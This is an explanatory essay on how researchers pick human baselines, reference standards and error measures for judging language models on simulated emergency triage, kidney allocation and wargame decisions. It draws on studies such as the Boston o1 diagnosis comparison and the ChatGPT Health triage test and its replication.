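# Choosing human baselines for judging language-model decisions in high-stakes simulations

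## Simulated life-and-death decisions and what a human baseline does

Researchers give large language models simulated high-stakes decisions, including cases from emergency medicine, organ transplantation and military crises, to learn how the models choose before hospitals or governments rely on them. To judge those choices, researchers compare them with a baseline. The baseline is often the performance of people, such as a triage nurse or a team of security experts, but it can also be a standard such as a rulebook or a moral principle. The same decisions can look good against one baseline and poor against another, so a claim that a model does better than people means little unless readers know which people it was compared with and who decided what counted as better.

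### The decisions

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments across the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. In a simulation, the model might read that a 59-year-old woman has had chest pain for an hour, has a heart rate of 104 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. It replies with a level from 1 to 5.

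*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) presents choices between two patients who need the same kidney, each described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. A pair built from these categories might be a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day and supports two relatives, and a 55-year-old who does not drink and supports nobody.

The military cases come from wargames, which are structured simulations of a conflict in which players choose actions in assigned roles. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses a wargame in which an American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the US president and pick from 21 actions, including holding fire and shooting at the vessels.

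### How researchers run a test

A medical test of a model usually starts from a vignette, a short written case that gives details such as a patient's symptoms and history. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, drew 9,368 vignettes from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. They kept each patient's real age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medicines, and added an invented first name because the records contain none. The researchers then put the vignette inside a prompt, the full text given to the model. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used a prompt that cast the model as a triage expert, defined the five ESI levels, ruled out race, insurance and housing as grounds for a rating, and allowed only one level as the answer.

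A model may answer the same prompt differently each time because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Researchers can turn off most of the randomness, or run the same case many times and record the spread of answers. Aljohani's team ran ten models five times each on 352 children's cases. Seven models gave the same answer to each case in all five runs. One small medical model did so on only 3.72% of cases, and the team dropped it from the rest of the study. Dickerson and colleagues left the randomness on and ran each model 60 times through 14 pairs of patients so they could compare the spread of its choices with the spread among people.

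Vignettes leave out much that a nurse would see in person, such as a patient's breathing, ability to walk and visible distress. Young and Matthews accept that their audit therefore measures how models rate a text, a narrower task than triage.

### The reference standard and the comparator

People can have either of two roles in scoring, and readers easily confuse them. They may supply the reference standard, which is the set of answers that count as correct, or they may serve as a comparator, whose answers researchers score against that standard alongside the model's.

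In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026), the human baseline was nurses in an Istanbul hospital, who rated 1,505 children on the ESI. Paediatric specialists rated the same children soon afterwards without seeing the nurses' ratings, and the specialists' ratings were the reference standard. The nurses matched the specialists on 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o on 76.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0% (both models are now old). The study does not measure how accurate the specialists were, because they score 100% by construction and nobody checked whether two of them would have given the same child the same level.

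*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used nurses' ratings as the ground truth. Two emergency physicians rechecked a sample of 50, with a third to settle disagreements. Nurses got barely half the cases right in another study, though the hospitals and scales differed. A study that treats nurses' ratings as correct cannot find that a model outperforms nurses. The same limit applies to *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, which covers 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki and takes the decisions of the physicians who triaged them as the standard. The best models matched the physicians on 61.7% of cases, and the study counted every disagreement as the model's error, even if the physician was wrong.

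Medical testing has long faced this problem. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which covers yes-or-no tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Comparing a new test with anything less shows only whether the two tests agree, and they can agree when both are wrong. A new test will agree poorly with the old one whether it is better or worse, and no statistical method can tell which it is. Where no reference standard exists, the FDA suggests that an expert panel may be able to construct one, provided that it works independently of the new test's results. Young and Matthews also distinguish agreement from correctness. When they report that a model rated a patient too low, they mean lower than the hospital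 did, and they do not claim that the patient would have come to harm.

Some simulations lack either an answer key or a human comparator. Lamparth and colleagues designed their crisis so that no action was best, so they had no answer key and used 214 experts in 48 teams as the comparator. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary nations and scored the moves on a scale of escalation, but included no human players. Their scores show how far the models escalated, but not whether people in the same roles would have escalated less.

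### Four candidate baselines

The clinicians who make the decision now are the natural baseline for a hospital that wants to know whether a model would improve on current care. A panel of experts with time to think and a procedure for settling disagreements is usually a harder test. A written protocol such as the ESI handbook determines the answer by rule, so anyone can check a decision against it.

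An ethical ideal, such as equal treatment or the greatest total benefit, provides a standard for judging decisions that doesn't depend on what people actually do. But these ideals can conflict. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios on which experts might well disagree, and labelled each answer by the value it expressed. For example, a medic who wants to save the most people may withhold scarce treatment from a patient with little chance of benefiting, while one who believes in moral desert may treat that patient first because he was hurt while helping others. Hu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the value they had chosen as the target.

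### Measuring errors

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard does, and over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent. Lower ESI numbers mean greater urgency, so if the standard is level 2, an answer of 3 is under-triage and an answer of 1 is over-triage. In the Istanbul study, the nurses under-triaged 34.5% of the children and over-triaged 12.4%, while Grok 3 under-triaged 16.6% and over-triaged 36.3%. Of the 129 children whom the specialists considered critical, Grok 3 recognised 126 and the nurses recognised 48. But only 37% of the children Grok 3 flagged as critical were critical by the specialists' standard. A low rate of missed emergencies can therefore reflect a tendency to overrate urgency.

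Percentage agreement treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters, corrected for chance, in which larger disagreements count more. In the common quadratic version a disagreement of one level costs 1 point and a disagreement of two levels costs 4, and

weighted kappa = 1 − (points observed ÷ points expected by chance).

Suppose the standard puts 25 of 100 patients at level 2, 50 at level 3 and 25 at level 4, and two raters use the levels in the same proportions. Assigning those ratings at random would give each rater about 100 penalty points. Both raters agree with the standard on 80 patients. Rater A is one level off on the other 20, which adds 1 point per patient, for a total of 20 points and a kappa of 0.80. Rater B is two levels off on the other 20, which adds 4 points per patient, for a total of 80 points and a kappa of 0.20.

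The weighting has a clinical rationale. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* points out that, on a colour-coded scale, rating a red patient yellow is less serious than rating a red patient green. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objected that weighted kappa plays down one-level errors and so makes triage scales look more reliable than they are. The results from the Boston vignettes partly support this objection. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest weighted kappa of the five models, 0.598, but it put 78% of the level-1 patients, who need resuscitation, at level 2.

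Bias and noise are patterns across many decisions. Bias is a systematic difference in decisions linked to a feature that should not matter, such as a patient's race or sex. A model shows bias if it rates 30 of 100 male patients as level 2, but only 20 when the same patients are described as female. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, by different deciders or by one decider at different times, such as when a model reads one vignette ten times and rates it level 2 seven times and level 3 three times.

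In a counterfactual test, researchers change one feature of a case and check whether the decision changes. The test picks up noise as well as bias, so they also need to know how often the answer changes when the case stays the same. When Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex and first name, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency rating in 12.0% of pairs, and those changes put the woman at the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but almost evenly in both directions. The researchers repeated identical cases only with Gemini-3-Flash, whose answers changed 0.4% of the time, so some of Nemotron's changes may be noise.

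### A constructed example: 100 emergencies

The numbers that follow are invented. Take 100 patients, half of them women, whose later course proved that they were true emergencies. The average nurse misses 15 of them, in the sense of rating them as able to wait. The protocol, applied exactly as written, misses 12. The model misses 10, and a panel of experts misses 5. (Treat these as long-run rates. In a real sample of 100, a count of 10 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 17%.)

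The model passes the tests against the nurse and the protocol but fails the test against the panel, missing twice as many emergencies as the panel does.

In this example, the reference standard is what later happened to the patients, and the panel is only a comparator. If the researchers had used the panel's ratings as the answer key, the panel would have missed nobody by definition. If the model had also caught all five patients the panel missed, those five would have counted as over-triage, and the model would have lost marks for correct decisions.

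If 8 of the model's 10 misses are women, it misses 16% of the women (8 of 50) and 4% of the men (2 of 50), so it fails a test of equal treatment, which the totals had hidden. But if the nurse's 15 misses were 8 women and 7 men, replacing her with the model would leave the women no worse off and catch five more men. Some people would call that progress and others an injustice, and the error counts are not enough to decide who is right.

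Error correlation, the degree to which different deciders make mistakes on the same cases, also matters. Suppose a nurse and the model both rate every patient, and an alarm from either is enough. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same emergency in only 1 or 2 cases in 100. If the model's 10 misses all lie among the nurse's 15, both miss those 10, and the nurse catches no emergency that the model misses. A related worry is monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model or algorithm. A patient whom one nurse misjudges may see a different nurse at the next hospital, but under a monoculture the same model would assess her again.

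A triage desk, a transplant service and a national security council may each need a different standard, which raises the question of which standard fits which decision. Where the standard is human performance, there is also the question of whether it is enough for a model to match it.

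## Judging models against the clinicians who make the decisions now

The strongest reason to use present practice as the baseline is that it is the alternative to using the model. If an emergency department rejects a triage model because it makes mistakes, whichever nurse is on shift will still rate each patient's urgency, and nurses make mistakes too. If the model makes fewer harmful errors than the nurses, patients do better with it, even if a panel of experts would outperform both.

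Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, already uses the current workflow as the benchmark for AI tools, according to the newsletter The Bandwidth. A tool has to do at least as well as that workflow. She noted that clinicians sometimes make documentation errors about as often as the tools being evaluated.

The argument can support a particular model only if someone has measured how well ordinary clinicians and that model make the same decision for the same kind of patient.

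### How accurate ordinary triage is

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. They used a formula to judge each nurse's rating by the care that followed. A level 3 rating counted as under-triage if the patient went on to need a ventilator, for example. A level 2 or 3 rating counted as over-triage if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans. When clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the formula's results, they agreed with it 96% of the time.

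By these definitions, nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits, rating 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. The second figure is small mainly because few visitors are critically ill. Among patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2, so about a third were placed in the middle or at the back of the queue. Nurses also under-rated 60.9% of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival. They put most of those patients at level 2, where they would still be seen quickly, but put 4,014 at level 3 or below. A model that caught half of those 4,014, without adding errors elsewhere, would have moved about 2,000 people up the queue over five years.

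The error rate depends heavily on which errors count. Sax and colleagues also counted only the errors they considered meaningful, such as a level 2 or 3 rating for someone who went home without having any tests, and found them in about 8% of visits.

Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies covering 510,777 adults. The ESI flagged about 82% of the patients who soon died or went to intensive care. That is better than the 65.9% found in California, but the two projects defined critical illness differently, and the share of deaths flagged ranged from 46% to 100% among the pooled studies. Tsiftsis, Tasioulis and Bampalis (2025), in *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, reported accuracy between 56% and 87% for the main five-level triage systems, and 63% for the ESI in their own setting.

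The effect of these errors depends on what happens after triage. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) used the Californian records for 5,929 patients with bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 46 minutes for a doctor to order a chest scan, against 37 minutes for those rated correctly, and they left the department for definitive care about an hour later. For heart attacks, the rating changed the time to the key tests by less than a minute, so a better triage model would have saved those patients very little time. This is probably because nurses in these hospitals run a heart tracing on anyone with suspicious symptoms, whatever the triage level.

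The Californian hospitals also differed from one another. Under-triage was three times as common in the worst department as in the best. Suppose one department under-triages 2% of its patients and another 6%. A model that under-triages 4% would help the second and harm the first, so a hospital that wants to apply the argument from the realistic alternative needs its own error rate. (The errors also fell unevenly by race and sex, which matters for the later question of bias.)

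### A model and two physicians in Boston

In April 2026, *Science* published a widely reported comparison of a language model with practising doctors. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, a December 2024 model that reasons step by step before answering, on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. The researchers randomly selected patients admitted to general medicine or intensive care during a two-week period. They used each patient's record as it stood at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission.

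The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) each read the record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians had read the entire file, including later visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without being told who or what had written them, and nearly always said they couldn't tell. A list counted as correct if it contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

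| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model's lead was largest when the record held least. By admission it was ahead of the better physician by two patients.

This experiment tested diagnosis, which is a different decision from triage. A nurse who cannot name an illness may still see that the patient needs a bed immediately. The triage record given to the model already included the nurse's urgency rating. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often centre more on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go next than on diagnostic accuracy. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, they counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss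 appeared in lists written from the triage information alone. An earlier version of o1 did not do significantly better than the physicians on this measure, and that result may be more relevant to triage than the headline one.

The sample also leaves out everyone the hospital sent home. In the Californian departments, only about one visit in eight ended in admission. A study of admitted patients cannot show how often a model would flag people who turn out to be fine.

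With only 76 patients, the scores are uncertain. The usual 95% interval around the model's score at triage runs from about 56% to 77%, and the physicians' intervals run from 44% to 66% and from 39% to 61%. The overlap doesn't settle whether the model did better, because all three judged the same patients and the evidence lies in the cases where one was right and another wrong. The model was right on nine more patients than the better physician. If it was right on 12 patients whom that physician got wrong, and wrong on 3 whom the physician got right, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. If the split was 20 and 11, chance would produce it about 15% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues used a regression that can allow for repeated judgements of the same patients, and found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

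The other weakness is that the study had only two physicians, which adding more patients would not fix. At the second stage their scores differed by 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the model's 11-point lead over the better one. If the two are treated as a random sample of all physicians, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 86% for the average physician's triage score. The formula is crude with so few people, but it correctly shows that two physicians' scores reveal almost nothing about physicians in general. Both were also specialists in internal medicine, and emergency physicians might have done better or worse. Press reports tended to omit these limitations. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave 55% as the figure for "physicians", although it was one physician's score.

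So the result supports the fairly narrow claim that o1 wrote better lists of diagnoses than two particular internists did from the early notes on admitted patients. That is still impressive for a model OpenAI has since replaced several times. But Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected that the study did not analyse where the model fails or for whom, so its errors might be concentrated among older patients or those with unusual symptoms. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data, but that this does not mean deploying the model would make a difference to patient care.

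### When the clinicians are also the answer key

The Thessaloniki study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, did test urgency, and with far more patients (39,375). It scored seven models from 2025 by their agreement with the 25 physicians who had triaged those patients. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with the physicians most, with a weighted kappa of 0.467, which the researchers class as moderate agreement.

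The raw agreement is less clear. The abstract gives 61.7% for the best models, while the detailed results give 59.4% for DeepSeek and 48.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures all leave out unusable answers, such as the name of a clinic that doesn't exist. DeepSeek gave unusable answers for 9.6% of patients. A hospital would have to count those as failures, which lowers DeepSeek's agreement with the physicians to about 54% of all patients.

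The 59.4% score measures agreement with the physicians, who make errors themselves, so a perfect model would not have scored 100%. Suppose the physicians give the right level to 85 of every 100 patients. A perfect model would disagree with them about the other 15 and score 85%. A model that copied all their decisions, including the errors, would rank above it with a score of 100%, even though only 85% of its ratings were correct.

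The same arithmetic limits what we can infer from a middling score. A model's true accuracy can be above or below its agreement score by as much as the physicians' error rate. It is lowest if the model repeated all of the physicians' mistakes and highest if the model was right every time they were wrong. If the Thessaloniki physicians were right 85% of the time, DeepSeek was right on between 44% and 74% of the patients it rated. If they were right only 63% of the time, the figure Tsiftsis and colleagues reported for their own setting, the range is 22% to 96%. Neither extreme is likely, but an agreement score alone can't rule them out.

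It would have helped a good deal to have a second physician rate the same patients independently. If two physicians match each other on 60% of cases, a model that matches one of them on 59% is doing about as well as a colleague would. If they match on 85%, it is doing much worse. Without that agreement rate, the study shows how closely the models reproduce one hospital's triage. That is useful if the hospital is happy with its triage and wants to automate it, but it cannot show whether a model would be an improvement.

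### Scoring both sides against what happened later

The remedy is to score both clinicians and models against what happened to the patients, such as admission to intensive care or death, rather than against anyone's rating. A model can then get credit for disagreeing with clinicians when they are wrong.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026), a meta-analysis, pooled four studies that took this approach with adult emergency patients. The systems were machine-learning models from 2018 to 2021 that estimate a patient's risk, and none was a large language model. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill above one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models averaged 0.874, and conventional triage in the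 same studies scored between 0.740 and 0.797. Some of that gap may arise because triage scales have only five levels, so many pairs of patients tie, and a tie counts as half a success.

The comparison favours the models, but the evidence is not strong. Of the 14 prediction-model studies in the wider review, Ashour and colleagues judged six to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. They also warn that ranking patients well is not enough to make good decisions. A hospital must also choose a cut-off, the level of risk at which a patient goes to the front of the queue. A lower cut-off catches more illness but causes more false alarms.

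They modelled 10,000 emergency visits. With AI-assisted triage, staff would miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness but respond to 45 to 120 more false alarms. These are projections from assumed rates of illness and assumed cut-offs, and no hospital has observed them. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four additional false alarms for each additional illness caught. Most people would probably accept that when the illness is a stroke and the false alarm occupies a bed for an hour. In a full department, though, that may take a bed from another sick patient. A hospital can use outcome data to estimate how many more false alarms come with catching one more illness, but it still has to decide whether that number is acceptable.

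Comparisons with nurses depend on the same choice. When a model misses fewer emergencies than nurses do but raises more false alarms, as Grok 3 did in Istanbul, we can't tell whether the model is better until the hospital decides how many false alarms it would accept for each emergency caught.

### Where outcomes mislead

Treatment changes outcomes, which can make a correct rating look like a mistake. Suppose a nurse gives level 2 to a woman with an early blood infection, who then gets antibiotics within the hour and recovers on an ordinary ward. A model later reads the same record and gives her level 3, which is less urgent. If ratings are scored by whether the patient entered intensive care or died, the model was right and the nurse raised a false alarm, even though the nurse's rating may be why the woman recovered. In studies of old records, hospitals treated every patient according to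 the clinicians' ratings, so clinicians can lose points when prompt treatment works, and a model that would have let the patient wait can gain them.

Formulas based on later care can also mislabel triage decisions for simpler reasons. Sax and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the records used in their 2025 study, from visits between 2016 and 2020. They agreed with more than 95% of the labels for under-triage and correct triage, but with fewer than half of the labels for over-triage. Some of the patients labeled as over-triaged had heart attacks that ambulance crews had already diagnosed. Nurses rightly put them at level 1, but the formula counted this as over-triage because the patients passed through the department too quickly to receive critical treatment there. Sax and colleagues dropped the over-triage cases from that analysis.

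Some outcomes are themselves human decisions. The Thessaloniki researchers also asked the models to predict whether the hospital would admit each patient, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, reached a kappa of about 0.46. But doctors decide whom to admit, and they may admit a patient out of caution or because nobody is at home to look after them. Scoring a model on admissions therefore again partly measures how well it imitates doctors. Death is a much more objective outcome, but it is rare, so studies need very large numbers of patients to detect a difference.

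Randomisation deals with the problem of treatment, because each group of patients receives the care that follows from its own method of triage. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system, the ESI or the Manchester Triage System, a scale widely used in Europe. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester system, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. The design is right for this question, but the effect is hard to believe. Triage changes the order in which staff see patients but not the treatments they give, and in California even serious under-triage mostly delayed care by minutes. Until other hospitals replicate the result, the trial is more useful as an example of a good method than as an estimate of the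 benefit.

For some decisions, no outcome could show which choice was right, however good the trial. If a transplant team gives a kidney to the younger of two patients, nobody learns how the older one would have fared with it. Even if they did, the number of years each would have lived does not determine who had the better claim. In a simulated military crisis, there is no later event to check the decision against. Researchers can still use present practice as a comparator by asking what transplant doctors or officers would have chosen, but a difference between their choices and the model's does not show that either is mistaken.

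### If current practice is poor

Ordinary triage may be too poor to serve as a standard. Nurses in the Californian study put about a third of critically ill adults at level 3 or lower, and Sax and colleagues have estimated that triage is wrong in two out of three visits by children. A model that places 30% of critically ill patients too low would beat nurses who place 34% too low, but the patients it misplaced would still be left waiting.

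Comparing a model with the clinicians who make the decisions now is meant to show whether it would be an improvement, not whether it is good enough. A hospital that can only choose between a nurse with a 34% error rate and a model with a 30% error rate should prefer the model, other things being equal, even though both are bad. But it can't call the model safe on that basis, because that claim needs a separate minimum standard. The minimum depends on the setting. Wandl and colleagues say overlooking one high-risk patient in five would be clearly unacceptable if triage were the only check, but they judge that the Emergency Severity Index performs reasonably well because doctors and nurses examine the patients again afterwards. A model that also took over the later checks would need a much lower error rate than one that only sorted the queue.

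I think the reply succeeds, but it leaves the argument more exposed on another side.

A hospital might improve triage without a model by retraining its staff, hiring another triage nurse or adopting the fifth version of the ESI. The Emergency Nurses Association published that version in 2023, with clearer wording at the decision points and a new examination for nurses, and the Californian figures predate it. If the money for the model could pay for one of these changes, the fair comparison is with triage after that change, which may be much harder to beat than triage today.

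Current practice is also starting to include AI. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses using an AI triage tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. In a hospital with such a tool, a new model has to outperform a nurse using it. In a commentary that Ranji discusses in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI. Testing their prediction would require a trial comparing physicians alone, physicians using the model, and the model alone. A trial without the second group could show that the model outperforms physicians working without AI, but many hospitals no longer work that way.

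## Judging models against expert panels

A panel of experts sets a higher bar than current practice. Its members have no queue of patients, and they can look up guidelines and correct one another's mistakes. If three doctors are each right on 80% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on about 90%. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all trained in the same place.

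The number of people who use a system is another argument for a high bar. A doctor usually examines a patient after the triage nurse does, but nobody checks the advice a chatbot gives to someone at home. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using its ChatGPT Health tool for health information. If one in a thousand of them had an emergency, each percentage point of under-triage would affect 400 people a day. On this view, a system with that reach should meet the standard of the best judgement available, not just average judgement. But someone deciding at home whether to go to hospital has no panel to ask, so a model could fall well short of the panel and still give better advice than the person would otherwise have had.

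Researchers also use panels because they often have no alternative. A patient in a vignette has no later outcome to check, so somebody has to decide the right answer. Real patients pose a similar problem. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out that most conditions have no single, error-free test.

### How a panel produces its answers

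Panel members usually begin by rating each case alone, without seeing the model's answers. The researchers measure how well the ratings agree, and the panel then settles the disputed cases. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists rated patients' records independently and were to be recalibrated if their agreement (kappa) fell below 0.60. It did not, but they still differed on 12 cases. They resolved five by discussion, and a third specialist decided the other seven.

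An adjudicator's binding decision gives researchers a reference answer, but that answer remains uncertain. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that researchers should treat it as one more expert opinion, because another adjudicator might have decided differently. Some teams therefore leave disputed cases open. For *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, paediatricians classified each child's infection, and the researchers recorded "indeterminate" when there was no majority.

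High agreement within a panel may also reflect habits its members share. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, checked for this by splitting six experts into two panels and giving both panels 20 of the same patients. Comparing their answers shows whether a different panel would have reached the same ones.

Researchers also have to decide how much information the panel sees. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of patients who had fainted, an outside committee reviewed the harder cases using everything doctors learned during long-term follow-up. That makes sense when the aim is to find out what was wrong with the patient. But a triage rating is made with limited information, so a panel that has seen a blood test the model has not may mark a reasonable rating as an error.

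### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations, which produced 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether there was an anchoring remark (such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious), and whether there was an obstacle to care (such as a lack of transport).

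The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

It also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Three physicians who co-wrote the paper supplied the reference standard. One of them, the lead author, had also compiled the guidelines the panel used. Those guidelines came from 58 professional societies and consensus bodies according to the published paper, or 56 according to Mount Sinai's press release. The physicians rated the vignettes independently and reached a very high Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.90. They accepted only one level for 30 of the vignettes and either of two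 neighbouring levels for the other 30.

On the vignettes with a single accepted level, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93.0% of responses where the answer was B and 76.9% where it was C, but only 35.2% where it was A and 48.4% where it was D. The headline that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the D vignettes.

That headline is based on 33 of the 64 responses to four vignettes. The vignettes covered two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health chose C for the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and for the DKA patient in 5 of 32. The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 of those responses. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate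 of 33 in 192, or about one in six. Neither figure is a general rate for emergencies, because each depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers chose to write.

In the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers questioned whether four emergency vignettes could support the main claim, and later objected that the 16 variations had changed the answers too little for the study to count as 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the small sample limited the precision of the rate, but replied that the failures they had found were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients.

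Some other findings depend much less on the panel. On the vignettes with two accepted levels, an anchoring remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, while race and sex had no significant effect. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a suicide helpline in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. This is clearly a fault even without an answer key, because normal laboratory results do not make a suicidal patient safe.

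### What a panel alone cannot show

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues had no human participants. Its three physicians only set the correct answers, so the study can't show whether a family doctor or a telephone triage nurse would have sent more of these patients to the emergency department than ChatGPT Health did. The researchers assert that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health under-triaged, but they didn't test this prediction, which they could have done by giving the vignettes to a few dozen clinicians.

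Human figures from other studies can be poor baselines. The Californian nurses' under-triage rate, for example, comes from real patients, a different scale and a very different mix of conditions. It can help much more to have people judge the same cases as the model. In the Istanbul study by Aygun and colleagues, ChatGPT 4o's kappa of 0.69 against the specialists looks unremarkable by itself, but the nurses' kappa on the same cases was 0.42.

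Testing a model against a panel alone still shows a developer which cases the model handles differently from careful experts, and whether it errs towards too much urgency or too little. OpenAI could use the asthma result to improve its product without knowing how nurses would have done. But the result doesn't support a claim that the product is worse than a clinician. It also doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or the panel made a questionable decision, which became the central dispute over the asthma patient.

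### A replication in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the 52% came from how the test asked for and scored answers. They tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now superseded, on the reference version of each of the 60 vignettes, which describes a white man with no anchoring remark and no obstacle to care.

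The study used four formats. The first was the original prompt. The second kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer, so the models replied in ordinary prose. For the third, the team rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, keeping every fact, and again let the models answer freely. The fourth used the same patient message but required a single-letter answer. Two of the six models under test then converted the prose answers into letters.

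The table shows how often the models sent the patient to the emergency department on the four vignettes that the 52% figure is based on. A range means the two judging models gave different results.

| Format | Asthma, with test results | Asthma, symptoms only | DKA, with test results | DKA, symptoms only | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 16.7% |
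| Original wording, prose | 5–6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1–5 of 6 | 35.4% |
| Patient message, prose | 7–8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 50.0% |
| Patient message, letter | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 20.8% |

The 50% in the third row is close to the original headline, but those answers did not advise waiting two days. For the DKA patient with no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no letter for that combination, and the judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded C. Every miss in this format was a C given to same-day advice of this kind. In the second format, one judge counted one of the six DKA answers as an emergency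 recommendation and the other counted five, although both read the same text.

The format had much less effect across all 60 vignettes than on the few that produced the headline result. The models' answers fell within the panel's accepted levels 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, 78.7% with patient messages answered in prose, and 84.4% with patient messages answered by letter.

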